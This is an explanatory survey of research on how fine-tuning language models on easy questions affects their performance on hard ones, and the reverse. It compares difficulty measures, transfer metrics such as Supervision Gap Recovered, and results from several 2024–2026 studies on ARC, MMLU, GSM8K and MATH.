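# Transfer between easy and hard training data in language model fine-tuning

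## Difficulty tiers and how transfer between them is measured

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, gives a language model a broad ability to continue almost any kind of text. A developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples from a particular task, such as exam questions with their answers. These examples differ in difficulty, and researchers study how training at one difficulty level affects performance at another. Easy-to-hard transfer is the change in performance on harder questions after training only on easier ones. Hard-to-easy transfer is the change in performance on easier questions after training only on harder ones. There is no obvious reason to expect the two to be equal.

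Most of the interest in easy-to-hard transfer comes from the cost of correct labels. Almost any adult can label a third-grade science question, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that even PhD students and PhD holders can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems wrong. Hard training data is therefore scarce, expensive and sometimes mislabelled. If easy-to-hard transfer is strong, a developer can buy cheap, clean labels and still train a model that does well on hard questions.

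Alignment researchers care about a more extreme version of this problem, called scalable oversight, which is how to give a model a good training signal when people can't tell whether its outputs are correct. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a setting where supervisors can reliably label only the easy examples, so a model would have to apply what it learned from them to the hard ones.

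Transfer from hard to easy problems matters because developers who train on the hardest problems they can find want their models to also solve easy ones without training on them. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that benchmarks made up only of very hard problems give little information about whether this happens. Hase and colleagues concluded that easy data is often nearly as good as hard data for hard tests, while Kordi and colleagues found weak transfer in both directions. These findings conflict, but the numbers cannot be compared directly because the two groups sorted questions by different measures of difficulty and scored transfer differently.

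### Fine-tuning on a chosen difficulty

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a pretrained model to reproduce given answers or worked solutions. The model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training measures how improbable the model found the given solution and then adjusts the model's parameters to make that solution more probable. The usual measure, in the form that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, write down, is an average over the T tokens of the solution:

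loss = −(1/T) × sum over t of log P(token t | question and earlier tokens)

If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or about 1.04. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. The formula has no term for difficulty, so a hard question affects training only through the text of its solution and how much that text differs from what the model would have written.

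In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers, a reward function scores them (typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO, a common variant, scores each answer against the others sampled for the same question. Experiments on vision-language models in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) support the idea that reinforcement learning implicitly concentrates on examples of medium difficulty, while SFT weights all examples equally. This evidence is partial, but it is a reason not to pool results from the two methods.

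"Training only on easy data" can also refer to two different setups. Hase and colleagues, like Kordi and colleagues, give a model trained on easy data no hard questions until the test. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, withhold only the answers to hard questions. They train a reward model, a second model that scores solutions, on easy mathematics problems, and then use it to score attempts at hard ones. The main model can therefore train on hard questions without labelled answers to them. This setup may well be more useful in practice, but its success is weaker evidence that easy questions alone teach a model to do hard ones.

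The word "finetuning" also covers different methods in different papers. Hase and colleagues apply it to QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and to a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. They also apply it to in-context learning, which puts a handful of solved examples in the prompt and changes no parameters. Kordi and colleagues update every parameter of the model in five passes over the training data.

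### The transfer matrix

The natural way to lay out results is in a transfer matrix, a table whose rows are training difficulty levels, whose columns are test difficulty levels, and whose cells contain scores. When both axes run from easy to hard, cells to the right of the diagonal show easy-to-hard transfer, and those to the left show hard-to-easy transfer.

| Training questions | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
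|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | same difficulty | easy-to-hard | easy-to-hard |
| Medium | hard-to-easy | same difficulty | easy-to-hard |
| Hard | hard-to-easy | hard-to-easy | same difficulty |

In a grid of training tiers against test tiers, each cell off the diagonal has a mirror cell with the two tiers swapped, so training on easy questions and testing on hard ones pairs with training on hard questions and testing on easy ones. Transfer is asymmetric when the gains in mirror cells differ. Raw scores can't be compared directly because nearly any model scores higher on easy test questions, whatever its training. Researchers first have to subtract a baseline from each test tier's scores.

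The distance from the diagonal also matters. A model that improves on questions slightly harder than its training set may gain nothing on much harder ones, and two tiers are too few to show where the improvement stops. Kordi and colleagues use ten difficulty levels, which gives 45 cells on each side of the diagonal. They fill these cells by single-bin training, which means fine-tuning on one level and testing on the others. They leave the diagonal blank because the training and test questions there would be the same.

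Reading a single average instead of the whole matrix can be badly misleading. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on chess puzzles up to a chosen Elo rating, a numerical scale of playing strength that is also used to rate puzzles. Training on easy puzzles raised the average score over the full test set above that of the untuned model, but it produced no improvement on the hard puzzles, those rated 2000 or more.

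### What makes a question easy or hard

A difficulty tier is a coarse group of questions of similar difficulty, such as easy, medium or hard. A difficulty bin is one of several equal-sized groups made by sorting questions by a numerical difficulty score. Both require a measure of difficulty, and the choice of measure matters more than it seems.

School grade is the most intuitive measure of difficulty. For ARC, a set of US grade-school science questions, Hase and colleagues count grades 3 to 5 as easy, 6 and 7 as medium, and 8 as hard. For their science and mathematics subset of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam benchmark, they count high-school questions as easy and college questions as hard, with no medium tier. Similarly, experts can rate each question on a short scale, which for ARC runs from one to three. MATH, a collection of competition problems, has five difficulty levels, and Sun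 and colleagues treat levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard.

Other measures use the number of steps in the solution or its length. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, Hase and colleagues call a problem easy if its reference solution takes two or three reasoning steps and hard if it takes six to eleven. Liu and colleagues run some experiments on artificial problems whose generator sets the exact number of arithmetic operations. For real mathematics data, they use the length of the reference chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer). To check this proxy, they had a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model attempt problems 32 times each, and it succeeded less often on problems with longer reference chains. Length probably does not work as well as a proxy outside mathematics. When Kordi and colleagues compared answer length with a difficulty score derived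 from models' results, the rank correlation was 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, where longer answers went with slightly easier questions.

Difficulty can also be measured from a model's behaviour. One measure is the pass rate, the share of sampled answers that are correct. Another is based on loss and uses the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. Hase and colleagues average that probability over models of around 7 billion parameters after training on successively larger samples, from 5 examples up to 900. They used these small models in place of human labellers, so a question that the small models get wrong represents one that people could not answer, and a 70-billion-parameter model is the student. These measures depend on the model used, so a problem that a small model solves one time in ten may be routine for a larger one.

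Item response theory (IRT) is an attempt to get past the quirks of any single model. It is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate question difficulty and test-taker ability together from a record of right and wrong answers. In studies of language models the test-takers are usually other language models, thousands of them, with results already on public leaderboards. The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, which has one difficulty number per question and one ability number per test-taker:

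P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 0.88 chance of answering a question of difficulty −1 correctly, a 0.50 chance at difficulty 1, and a 0.12 chance at difficulty 3. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, whatever the question.

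Fitting the model by maximum likelihood means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded answers most probable. At the best fit, the predicted number of correct answers to each question equals the observed number. So if every test-taker attempted every question, the Rasch model orders the questions the same way as percentage correct does. In that case, IRT adds only a common scale for questions and test-takers.

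More elaborate versions add parameters, and researchers disagree about whether they help. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, allow for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here c is the chance of guessing right. With four options and c = 0.25, the 0.12 probability above becomes 0.34. Kordi and colleagues tried this model, which seems more realistic, but went back to the plain Rasch model. With the guessing parameter, the fit sometimes treated easy questions as guessable and assigned them a high difficulty. A version with four parameters per question gave middling difficulty scores to questions that no model had answered correctly.

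These measures often disagree about the same question. In one third-grade ARC question, the correct answer is that a rolling ball speeds up when pushed in the direction of its motion. On the IRT scale of Kordi and colleagues, this question falls in the hardest tenth. Difficulty labels also depend on the dataset. The MATH problems in the Kordi study all come from level 5, so Sun and colleagues would classify even the easiest bin as hard. If transfer from "easy" to "hard" fails in one study and succeeds in another, the two results may cover entirely different ranges of difficulty.

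### Three yardsticks for transfer

Once the questions are sorted by difficulty and the models are trained, there are at least three ways to measure transfer from the scores, and they can give quite different impressions of the same data. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Each is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, and the three training sets are the same size.

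| Training data (invented example) | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 80 | 30 |
| Easy questions only | 88 | 36 |
| Hard questions only | 82 | 40 |
| Mixed difficulties | 87 | 39 |

Kordi and colleagues report the simplest measure, which is the gain over the zero-shot baseline (the model's score before fine-tuning, with no examples in the prompt). Hase and colleagues introduced a second measure, Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), which is the gain on hard questions from training on easy data, divided by the gain on the same questions from training on hard data.

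SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on the hard test, after easy training, hard training and no training respectively. An SGR of 100% means that easy data worked as well as hard data, and 0% means that it worked no better than no training. Hase and colleagues define the ratio only for hard tests, but swapping easy and hard gives the equivalent ratio for easy tests. The third measure is the difference from a mixed-difficulty baseline, a model trained on the same number of questions drawn at random from all difficulties. Ding and colleagues train one model on each of seven difficulty bins, then subtract the baseline's score from each model's score.

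| Yardstick | Easy-to-hard | Hard-to-easy |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over zero-shot | 36 − 30 = +6 points | 82 − 80 = +2 points |
| Share of gain recovered | 6/10 = 60% | 2/8 = 25% |
| Difference from mixture | 36 − 39 = −3 points | 82 − 87 = −5 points |

One researcher could correctly report that training on easy data improved performance on hard examples by 6 points, and another could correctly report that it did worse than training on a random sample. The transfer is real, but a developer with access to a mixed training set would still do better to train on that set.

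In this example, easy-to-hard transfer comes out ahead on all three measures, but that result depends on counting gains in percentage points. The untrained model gets 70% of the hard questions wrong and only 20% of the easy ones, so there is far more room to improve on the hard test. Measured as a share of the untrained model's errors, hard-to-easy transfer is slightly ahead: the hard-trained model removed 2 of the 20 points of error on the easy test, or 10%, while the easy-trained model removed 6 of the 70 points on the hard test, or about 9%.

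The first two measures depend heavily on the zero-shot score, which can reflect the prompt as much as the model's knowledge. If a better prompt had raised the zero-shot score on hard questions from 30 to 34, the easy-to-hard gain would shrink from 6 points to 2 and the SGR from 60% to 33%, while the comparison with the mixture would not change. Real baselines can be very low: Hase and colleagues report that Llama-2-70b scored 4.8% on GSM8K with no examples and 56.2% with eight worked examples in its prompt. Some of such an increase could come from showing the model what an answer should look like. They tested that explanation on two other datasets, using trivially simple questions in the right format, and concluded that format alone was not enough.

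SGR is also unreliable when hard training barely helps, because it then divides by a small number, and a point or two of noise in any of the three scores can change the ratio greatly. On the hard questions of StrategyQA, a set of yes/no trivia questions that require combining facts, Hase and colleagues estimated an SGR of 0.72 with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.93, which is consistent with no recovery at all. The ratio also requires the score for training and testing on hard questions, which is a diagonal cell, so it can't be computed from a matrix with a blank diagonal like the one in Kordi and colleagues. Sun and colleagues declined to use a measure of this type because their easy-trained models sometimes beat models trained on the full range of difficulties, and a "share recovered" above 100% is hard to interpret.

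Performance gap recovered, from Burns and colleagues, is easy to confuse with SGR because the two ratios look similar. It applies when a weak model labels the training data for a strong one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives it as (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak). Its floor is the weak supervisor's score, whereas SGR's floor is the strong model's own untrained score. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained score because a strong model with no training can outscore a weak model with plenty, and a floor set by the weak model would then inflate the result.

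The mixed baseline avoids the zero-shot problem, but its difficulty depends on the source corpus. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) held the amount of translation training data constant and found that accuracy on specialist terms rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% with only hard ones. A random sample came close to the all-hard result because the corpus was rich in hard sentences, which made the sample moderately hard. A random sample from a mostly easy corpus would have been an easier baseline to beat.

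Comparisons with a mixture can also reflect differences other than difficulty. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own outputs. It reports that training on very easy or very hard mathematics generally produced worse results than training on a diverse mixture. But the easy problems, the hard problems and the mixture came from three separate datasets, so style and topic changed along with difficulty. Ding and colleagues drew their random subsets from the same pool as their bins, which makes their comparison cleaner.

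## Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Most of the optimism about easy training data goes back to two 2024 papers, both on models of the Llama 2 generation. Hase and colleagues tested their models on questions ranging from school science to college physics, and Sun and colleagues tested theirs on competition mathematics.

### The comparison on human-graded questions

Hase and colleagues used four public datasets. Three were ARC (about 3,500 grade-school science questions), GSM8K (about 2,000 arithmetic word problems) and StrategyQA (about 2,300 yes/no trivia questions). The fourth was a subset of MMLU they call MMLU-STEM-5, which covers mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science and has 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones.

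They ranked questions by six human measures of difficulty: school grade, expert rating, cognitive skill, number of reasoning steps, question length and answer length. The cognitive-skill scale comes from Bloom's taxonomy, an educational classification, and runs from remembering a fact (1) to evaluating (5). A seventh measure was the loss-based score from smaller models. They set the cut-offs for the two lengths and the loss-based score at the 30th and 70th percentiles, and chose the others by hand. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, but the accuracy of Llama-2-70b, the main model in the study, fell as difficulty rose on all of them, except for answer length on MMLU. Each measure therefore captures something about difficulty, but the set of questions that count as hard differs from one measure to another.

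The researchers gave models easy or hard examples using in-context learning (eight or ten solved questions in the prompt), QLoRA, and a linear probe (a classifier on a frozen model). To train a probe, they ran the question with each answer choice through the model, took the activations at the last token, and fitted a weighted sum of them to score the correct choice highest. The probes and QLoRA both used 160 training questions, because a larger training set would have left too few of the 603 college questions for testing. The researchers ran every experiment with five random selections of training questions.

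With 160 questions and a batch size of 50, QLoRA made only about 12 updates to its weights, which can hardly teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. In the slides for a talk on the paper, they describe the aim as eliciting knowledge that the developer lacks but suspects the model has, rather than teaching the model something new.

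### How much of the gain easy data recovered

The main results are for Llama-2-70b with examples in the prompt. The table gives SGR, the share of the gain from hard examples that easy examples also produce, with 95% intervals.

| Dataset and measure | Easy tier | Hard tier | SGR, hard test | SGR, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 3–5 | 8 | 96% ± 10 | 100% ± 9 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1 | 3 | 98% ± 36 | 96% ± 8 |
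| ARC, cognitive skill | 1–2 | 4–5 | 100% ± 20 | 98% ± 8 |
| MMLU-STEM-5, level | High school | College | 97% ± 59 | 100% ± 27 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72% ± 93 | 87% ± 32 |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79% ± 60 | 98% ± 39 |

The paper's main finding is that all six estimates on hard questions fall between 70% and 100%. In the worked example from the slides, accuracy on hard questions was 83.1% with no examples, 89.7% with easy ones and 89.9% with hard ones, a difference of 0.2 points between easy and hard examples.

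The evidence that easy data is nearly as good as hard data is much weaker outside ARC. Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but the p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA were both 0.08. They also tested only whether SGR differs from zero, meaning whether easy examples helped at all. Showing that easy data is nearly as good as hard data requires the whole interval to be close to 100%, and only the ARC results by grade and by cognitive skill come near that. The MMLU interval runs from 38% to well over 100%.

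SGR also doesn't show how much there was to gain from training. On MMLU-STEM-5 overall, Llama-2-70b scored 48.3% with no examples and 56.8% with ten examples of mixed difficulty, while QLoRA reached only 52.8%, so easy and hard data could differ by only a few points. GSM8K had far more room for improvement, with a zero-shot score below 5%, and easy examples fell further short of hard ones. A high SGR also doesn't mean a model is competent on hard questions. On the hard GSM8K problems, training on each of the three difficulty tiers gave scores between 23.7% and 28.2%.

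With QLoRA, SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but easy data transferred less well to the hard problems on GSM8K. Across the table, easy data did best on multiple-choice questions, where the model only had to rank four given answers, and less well on StrategyQA and GSM8K, where it had to write out several steps of reasoning.

Model size made little difference. On the college questions, SGR was near 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a post on the Allen Institute for AI blog, Hase (2024) took this as a sign that easy-to-hard transfer would stay about as good as hard-to-hard transfer as models improved. Results from three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for that forecast.

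SGR fell when the difficulty gap between training and test data was larger. Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b on college questions with grade-school science examples from ARC in the prompt. SGR was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade ones. This is a fairly clean comparison of difficulty because both sets of examples come from ARC. The larger fall from 97% with high-school examples is harder to interpret, because those examples came from MMLU, the same dataset as the test questions. It is still surprising that 3rd-grade science examples recovered more than half of the gain.

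Hase and colleagues suggest that training on easy questions may help with hard ones because a few correct answers lead the model to rely on an internal representation of truthfulness, which would be the same for both. Their test with trivially simple questions is evidence that the answer format isn't the whole explanation, since the best prompt with real questions significantly beat the others in three of four comparisons. However, hard StrategyQA examples gave Llama-2-70b no improvement without a chain of thought, which is difficult for any simple account to explain.

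Memorisation is another possible explanation. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the models' pretraining data included the test questions, and they report that Qwen-72b appeared to have been trained on StrategyQA questions with worked reasoning. If the answers to hard questions were in a model's pretraining data, almost any prompt that gets it to answer properly will produce results that look like easy-to-hard transfer.

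### What hard examples did for easy questions

The appendix of the same paper has the reverse comparison, with easy test questions. Training on hard examples worked better than training on easy ones for some datasets and worse for others, with no sign of a general advantage for either.

Results on the full test sets were similar. Easy examples recovered between 87% and 100% of the gain from hard examples, with narrower intervals than on the hard questions alone. On GSM8K, hard examples were better for hard problems, but easy examples were better for easy and medium ones, and the two were about even over the whole test set. On this dataset at least, training on hard examples did not provide all the benefits of training on easy ones.

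Hase and colleagues cite the even result on the full test set to make the weaker GSM8K transfer seem less serious, but this is a weak defence if the developer cares about hard problems. Only 333 of the 2,065 problems in that test set were hard, so a four-point deficit on them would lower the overall score by about 0.6 points, which is easy to miss or to offset with gains on the other problems. The full-test comparison also used examples in the prompt, so it doesn't directly address the weak result with QLoRA.

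### When easy labels are cheaper or cleaner

The comparisons so far use equal numbers of correctly labelled questions. A developer with a fixed budget would face a different choice, which Hase and colleagues studied in two further experiments using linear probes on Llama-2-70b.

To compare costs, the researchers assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, so a budget that buys 20 hard questions buys 40 easy ones. They trained probes on between 10 and 320 questions and found that, at equal cost, easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. This follows almost directly from the earlier results. If an easy example is nearly as useful as a hard one, two easy examples will usually be more useful than one hard one, at least until extra examples stop helping.

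The 1:2 ratio comes from MMLU-STEM-5, which has almost twice as many high-school questions as college questions, and not from measured labeling costs. In medicine or law, hard questions might cost much more to label relative to easy ones, which would strengthen the case for easy data.

For label noise, they assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. With 160 training questions from MMLU-STEM-5, easy data was the better choice once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. These rates are plausible. Estimated expert accuracy is about 90% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the error rate on GPQA is more than twice as high. But the two figures come from different benchmarks with different experts, and the case for easy data is weaker wherever specialists can label hard questions reliably. Real mistakes may also follow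 a pattern that a model could learn, such as a common misconception, and an error rate alone doesn't capture this.

To score the models, Hase and colleagues needed hard questions with trustworthy answers, so both experiments were limited to questions that people can label. They acknowledge that the results may not extend to problems, such as open scientific questions, where no amount of human effort yields a reliable answer.

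### Writing solutions and grading them

Sun and colleagues used MATH, a more demanding test of training on easy data. Its problems have no answer choices, and a model must usually write several correct steps to reach the answer. They trained the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematics model built on Code Llama and Llama 2, and tested them on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from all five difficulty levels. The worked solutions came from PRM800K, where GPT-4 wrote them and people annotated them step by step, and from MetaMath, where ChatGPT wrote them.

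Sun and colleagues call a model that writes solutions a generator and a model that scores them an evaluator. Generators trained only on levels 1 to 3 scored slightly below those trained on all levels. The gap on the full test was 0.8 points for both model sizes with PRM800K solutions. With MetaMath solutions, it was 1.4 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger one (32.2% against 35.4%). They suspect that the models learned little from the PRM800K solutions beyond the format of an answer, so it would hardly matter which problems the solutions came from.

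On the hard problems alone, the order changed. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter generator:

| Training problems | PRM800K, all levels | PRM800K, levels 4–5 | MetaMath, all levels | MetaMath, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | 20.6 | 9.9 | 31.4 | 13.7 |
| Easy (1–3) | 19.8 | 12.2 | 30.0 | 14.9 |
| Hard (4–5) | 18.4 | 13.0 | 30.4 | 15.3 |

The easy-trained generator did better on hard problems than the one with access to every level, and nearly as well as the hard-trained one. Sun and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty generalising in both directions, but the table is only weak evidence for this. The reported percentages imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the difference between 14.9% and 15.3% is one problem, and the difference between 9.9% and 12.2% is six. The difficulty in generalising from hard to easy problems is somewhat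 clearer in the PRM800K runs, where the hard-trained generator's scores imply about 24% on the easy problems, compared with 28.2% for the easy-trained one.

Sun and colleagues' more original idea was to train evaluators on easy problems and use them on hard ones. An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is correct, while a process reward model scores each step. The team also trained a combined model on both outcome and step-level data. They expected evaluators to transfer better than generators because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and a long solution can be checked one step at a time. A hard problem may need an idea that never comes up in easy ones, but many of its steps, such as substituting a value or rearranging an equation, will be familiar.

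The simplest use of an evaluator is weighted voting. The generator writes many solutions to the same problem, the evaluator scores each one, and the answer with the highest total score is chosen. Plain majority voting would choose the most frequent answer. One of the paper's examples is a level 5 problem about finding the length of a hallway that a robot travels in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The most common answer, with 139 votes, was 36 metres, which comes from dividing 90 by 2.5 and ignoring the units. The correct answer, 10 metres, got 99 votes. Weighted voting chose the correct answer because the evaluator gave most of the wrong solutions low scores, so the total was 23.7 for 10 metres and 11.3 for 36 metres.

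Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on hard problems than on easy ones. Sun and colleagues concluded that evaluators transfer from easy to hard better than generators do. That's plausible, but the comparison doesn't quite establish it. The majority is often already right on easy problems, so any decent evaluator has more room to improve the results on hard ones, whatever it was trained on. A direct test would compare easy-trained evaluators with evaluators trained on all levels, but the voting experiments used only easy-trained ones.

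Later work on newer generators gives some support to this alternative reading. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) tested existing reward models with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B. Search guided by a reward model was more accurate on hard questions than search guided by agreement among the samples, but less accurate on easy ones. These were general reward models that their developers had not designed to test easy-to-hard transfer, and they still improved accuracy on the hard questions.

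The evaluators also helped in programming. On APPS, a set of coding problems, Sun and colleagues trained 34-billion-parameter Code Llama models on introductory problems only. With one attempt per problem, the generator fully solved 6.0% of the interview-level problems, compared with 5.0% for a generator trained on all difficulty levels. When an easy-trained outcome reward model picked the best of 16 attempts, the easy-trained generator's score rose to 10.7%. Much of the gain comes from having 16 attempts, but the extra attempts help only if the evaluator can identify a good one. At least one of the 16 was correct for 18.3% of the interview problems, and the evaluator picked a correct attempt for a little over half of those.

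### Reinforcement learning with an easy-trained evaluator

An evaluator can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, so the generator can train on hard problems without known answers. Sun and colleagues tried this with PPO, which updates a model on fresh samples of its own answers, and with iterative DPO, which trains it over several rounds to prefer the better of two answers. All models in the table have 7 billion parameters and trained first on MetaMath solutions, which were limited to easy problems for every model except the fine-tuned one in the second row.

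| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| SFT on all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| PPO on easy problems, known answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| PPO on all problems, known answers | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| PPO on all problems, easy answers and evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Iterative DPO on easy problems, easy answers and evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
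| Iterative DPO on all problems, easy answers and evaluator | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

The 34.0% result attracted attention because a model with human supervision on only the easy problems had beaten models with answers to every problem, including the previous best reinforcement-learning result of 33.0%. The larger model reached 52.5% when an evaluator ranked 1,024 attempts at each problem, though both scores are now only of historical interest.

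The 34.0% is weaker evidence of transfer to hard problems than it looks, though, because the evaluator mostly improved the generator on easy problems, the level it had trained on. The best models solved 26 more of the 500 test problems than models trained with SFT on easy problems, and about 23 of those 26 were easy. On the roughly 262 hard problems, the number solved rose only from 39 to 42.

It is also unclear whether training on hard problems helped. Iterative DPO reached the same 34.0% without hard problems, and fell to 29.2% when they were added. The PPO runs added the evaluator and the hard problems together, so either could have caused the small improvement over training on easy problems with known answers. The runs that started from PRM800K solutions support the method more. In those runs, PPO with the evaluator and all problems raised accuracy on hard problems from 12.2% to 14.9%,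 a gain of about seven problems. PPO on hard problems with known answers and no evaluator lowered it to 9.2%. A weak generator rarely solves hard problems, so rewarding only correct final answers gives it little to learn from, while scoring each step can still distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones.

### Evidence from newer models

Most later studies changed the task and the training method as well as the model, so they test parts of the 2024 claims but do not repeat the original experiments.

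*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides some newer support for using an evaluator where answers are missing. It used reinforcement learning on 1,758 mathematics problems that the starting model mostly failed. A 27-billion-parameter judge scored individual steps without access to the answers. After 50 training steps, accuracy on MATH500 rose by 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.8. On level 5 problems it rose by 4.1 points, though with a p-value of 0.07. The judge's reward worked as well as known answers when training covered the whole MATH training set, but less well on the hard problems. These results bear on only half of Sun and colleagues' claim, because the judge was not restricted to easy training data.

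The broader claim that easy data is nearly as good as hard data for hard tests has held up less well. Kordi and colleagues found limited transfer after fully fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on data from narrow bands of difficulty. In reinforcement learning, *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that a Qwen3-4B model trained on easy problems did no better on a 2025 competition exam than it had before that training. The exam had only 15 questions, however, and the model trained on hard problems was ahead by just one.

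*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested easy-to-hard methods, and methods that use no labels, on datasets built to be difficult. In some, a feature other than truth stood out in the text. Others had uneven numbers of correct and incorrect examples, or included questions that the model could not answer. Every method did significantly worse than on ordinary datasets. If easy examples lead a model to rely on its own sense of what is true, as the proposed explanation holds, they should have kept working despite such distractions. A benchmark like ARC is much tidier than most data a developer would collect, and some of the strong transfer in 2024 may have depended on that.

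## Training on hard questions and testing on easy ones

Easy questions are cheap to label, so few developers have to rely on hard data alone, and hard-to-easy transfer has probably received less attention than the reverse as a result. Hase and colleagues found that neither easy nor hard training examples had a general advantage on easy test questions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a conclusion more favourable to hard data in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, but their measure should be interpreted with care.

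### Pairs of easy and hard questions

Someone who can do calculus can nearly always do arithmetic. To test whether language models that can solve hard problems can also solve easier ones, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 732 pairs of easy and hard questions: 298 in mathematics, 164 in programming and 270 in following instructions. The easy questions came from public benchmarks, and the mathematics ones were three-step GSM8K problems. GPT-4 wrote several harder versions of each question, and human annotators picked the best one and corrected it.

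Within each pair, the easy question must require only some of the steps or knowledge that the hard one does. For example, one easy question asks how many bedrooms are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard question adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. This is stricter than ordering questions by school grade or step count, because nobody can properly solve the hard question without being able to solve the easy one.

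The consistency score is the chance that a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it answered the hard one correctly. The researchers sampled up to 20 answers to each question to estimate the model's probability of success, a for the easy question and b for the hard one, and then summed over all the pairs:

consistency score = sum of (a × b) / sum of b

This score is an average of the easy-question probabilities that gives more weight to pairs whose hard question the model can solve. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score across the three subjects, 92.2%, and Baichuan2-7B-Chat had the lowest, 51.0%. GPT-4's mistakes on easy questions included using irrelevant information and counting from day 1 instead of day 0.

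Every model's consistency score was higher than its accuracy on all the easy questions. One simple explanation is that each model is better at some topics than others, so a model that can solve the hard question on a topic will usually be good at the easy one too. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that answering hard questions correctly helps a model answer easy ones, but the model answers each question separately, so a correct answer to the hard question can't help it with the easy one.

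They also define a relative consistency score, which compares a model's consistency with a floor and a ceiling for models of similar ability:

relative consistency score = (consistency − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the model's accuracy on the easy questions, which is what the consistency score would be if success on easy and hard questions were unrelated. The ceiling is what the score would be if a exceeded b by the same amount in every pair. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo had a consistency score of 88.1%, a floor of 85.5% and a ceiling of 93.0%, so its relative score was 35%. Llama2-70B-Chat had a lower consistency score, 74.7%, but its floor was 34.5% and its ceiling 83.8%, so its relative score was 82%.

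Yang and colleagues took 2,500 easy and 2,500 hard problems from GSM8K, judging difficulty by the number of reasoning steps. They used LoRA, the method that QLoRA builds on, to fine-tune Llama3-8B on sets of 2,500 problems with different proportions of hard ones. They trained three models on each mixture, with different random seeds. Both scores generally rose with the share of hard problems, but a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy gave better consistency than hard problems alone. Yang and colleagues report the scores for each mixture only in a chart. Hard examples in the prompt also gave higher consistency than easy ones.

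### Why consistency can rise while accuracy falls

Yang and colleagues give no accuracies for the tuned models, and without them it's impossible to tell whether hard training improved the answers to easy questions. Consistency can rise even when a model gets worse at both kinds of question, as in this invented example with 100 pairs:

| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
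| Hard questions solved | 50 | 40 |
| Easy partners of those questions solved | 45 of 50 | 38 of 40 |
| Other easy questions solved | 35 of 50 | 38 of 60 |
| All easy questions solved | 80 | 76 |
| Consistency score | 90% | 95% |
| Relative consistency score | 20% | 32% |

The relative score might seem to solve the problem, since it takes easy accuracy into account. But substituting the definitions of the floor and ceiling reduces it to

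relative consistency score = covariance(a, b) / variance(b)

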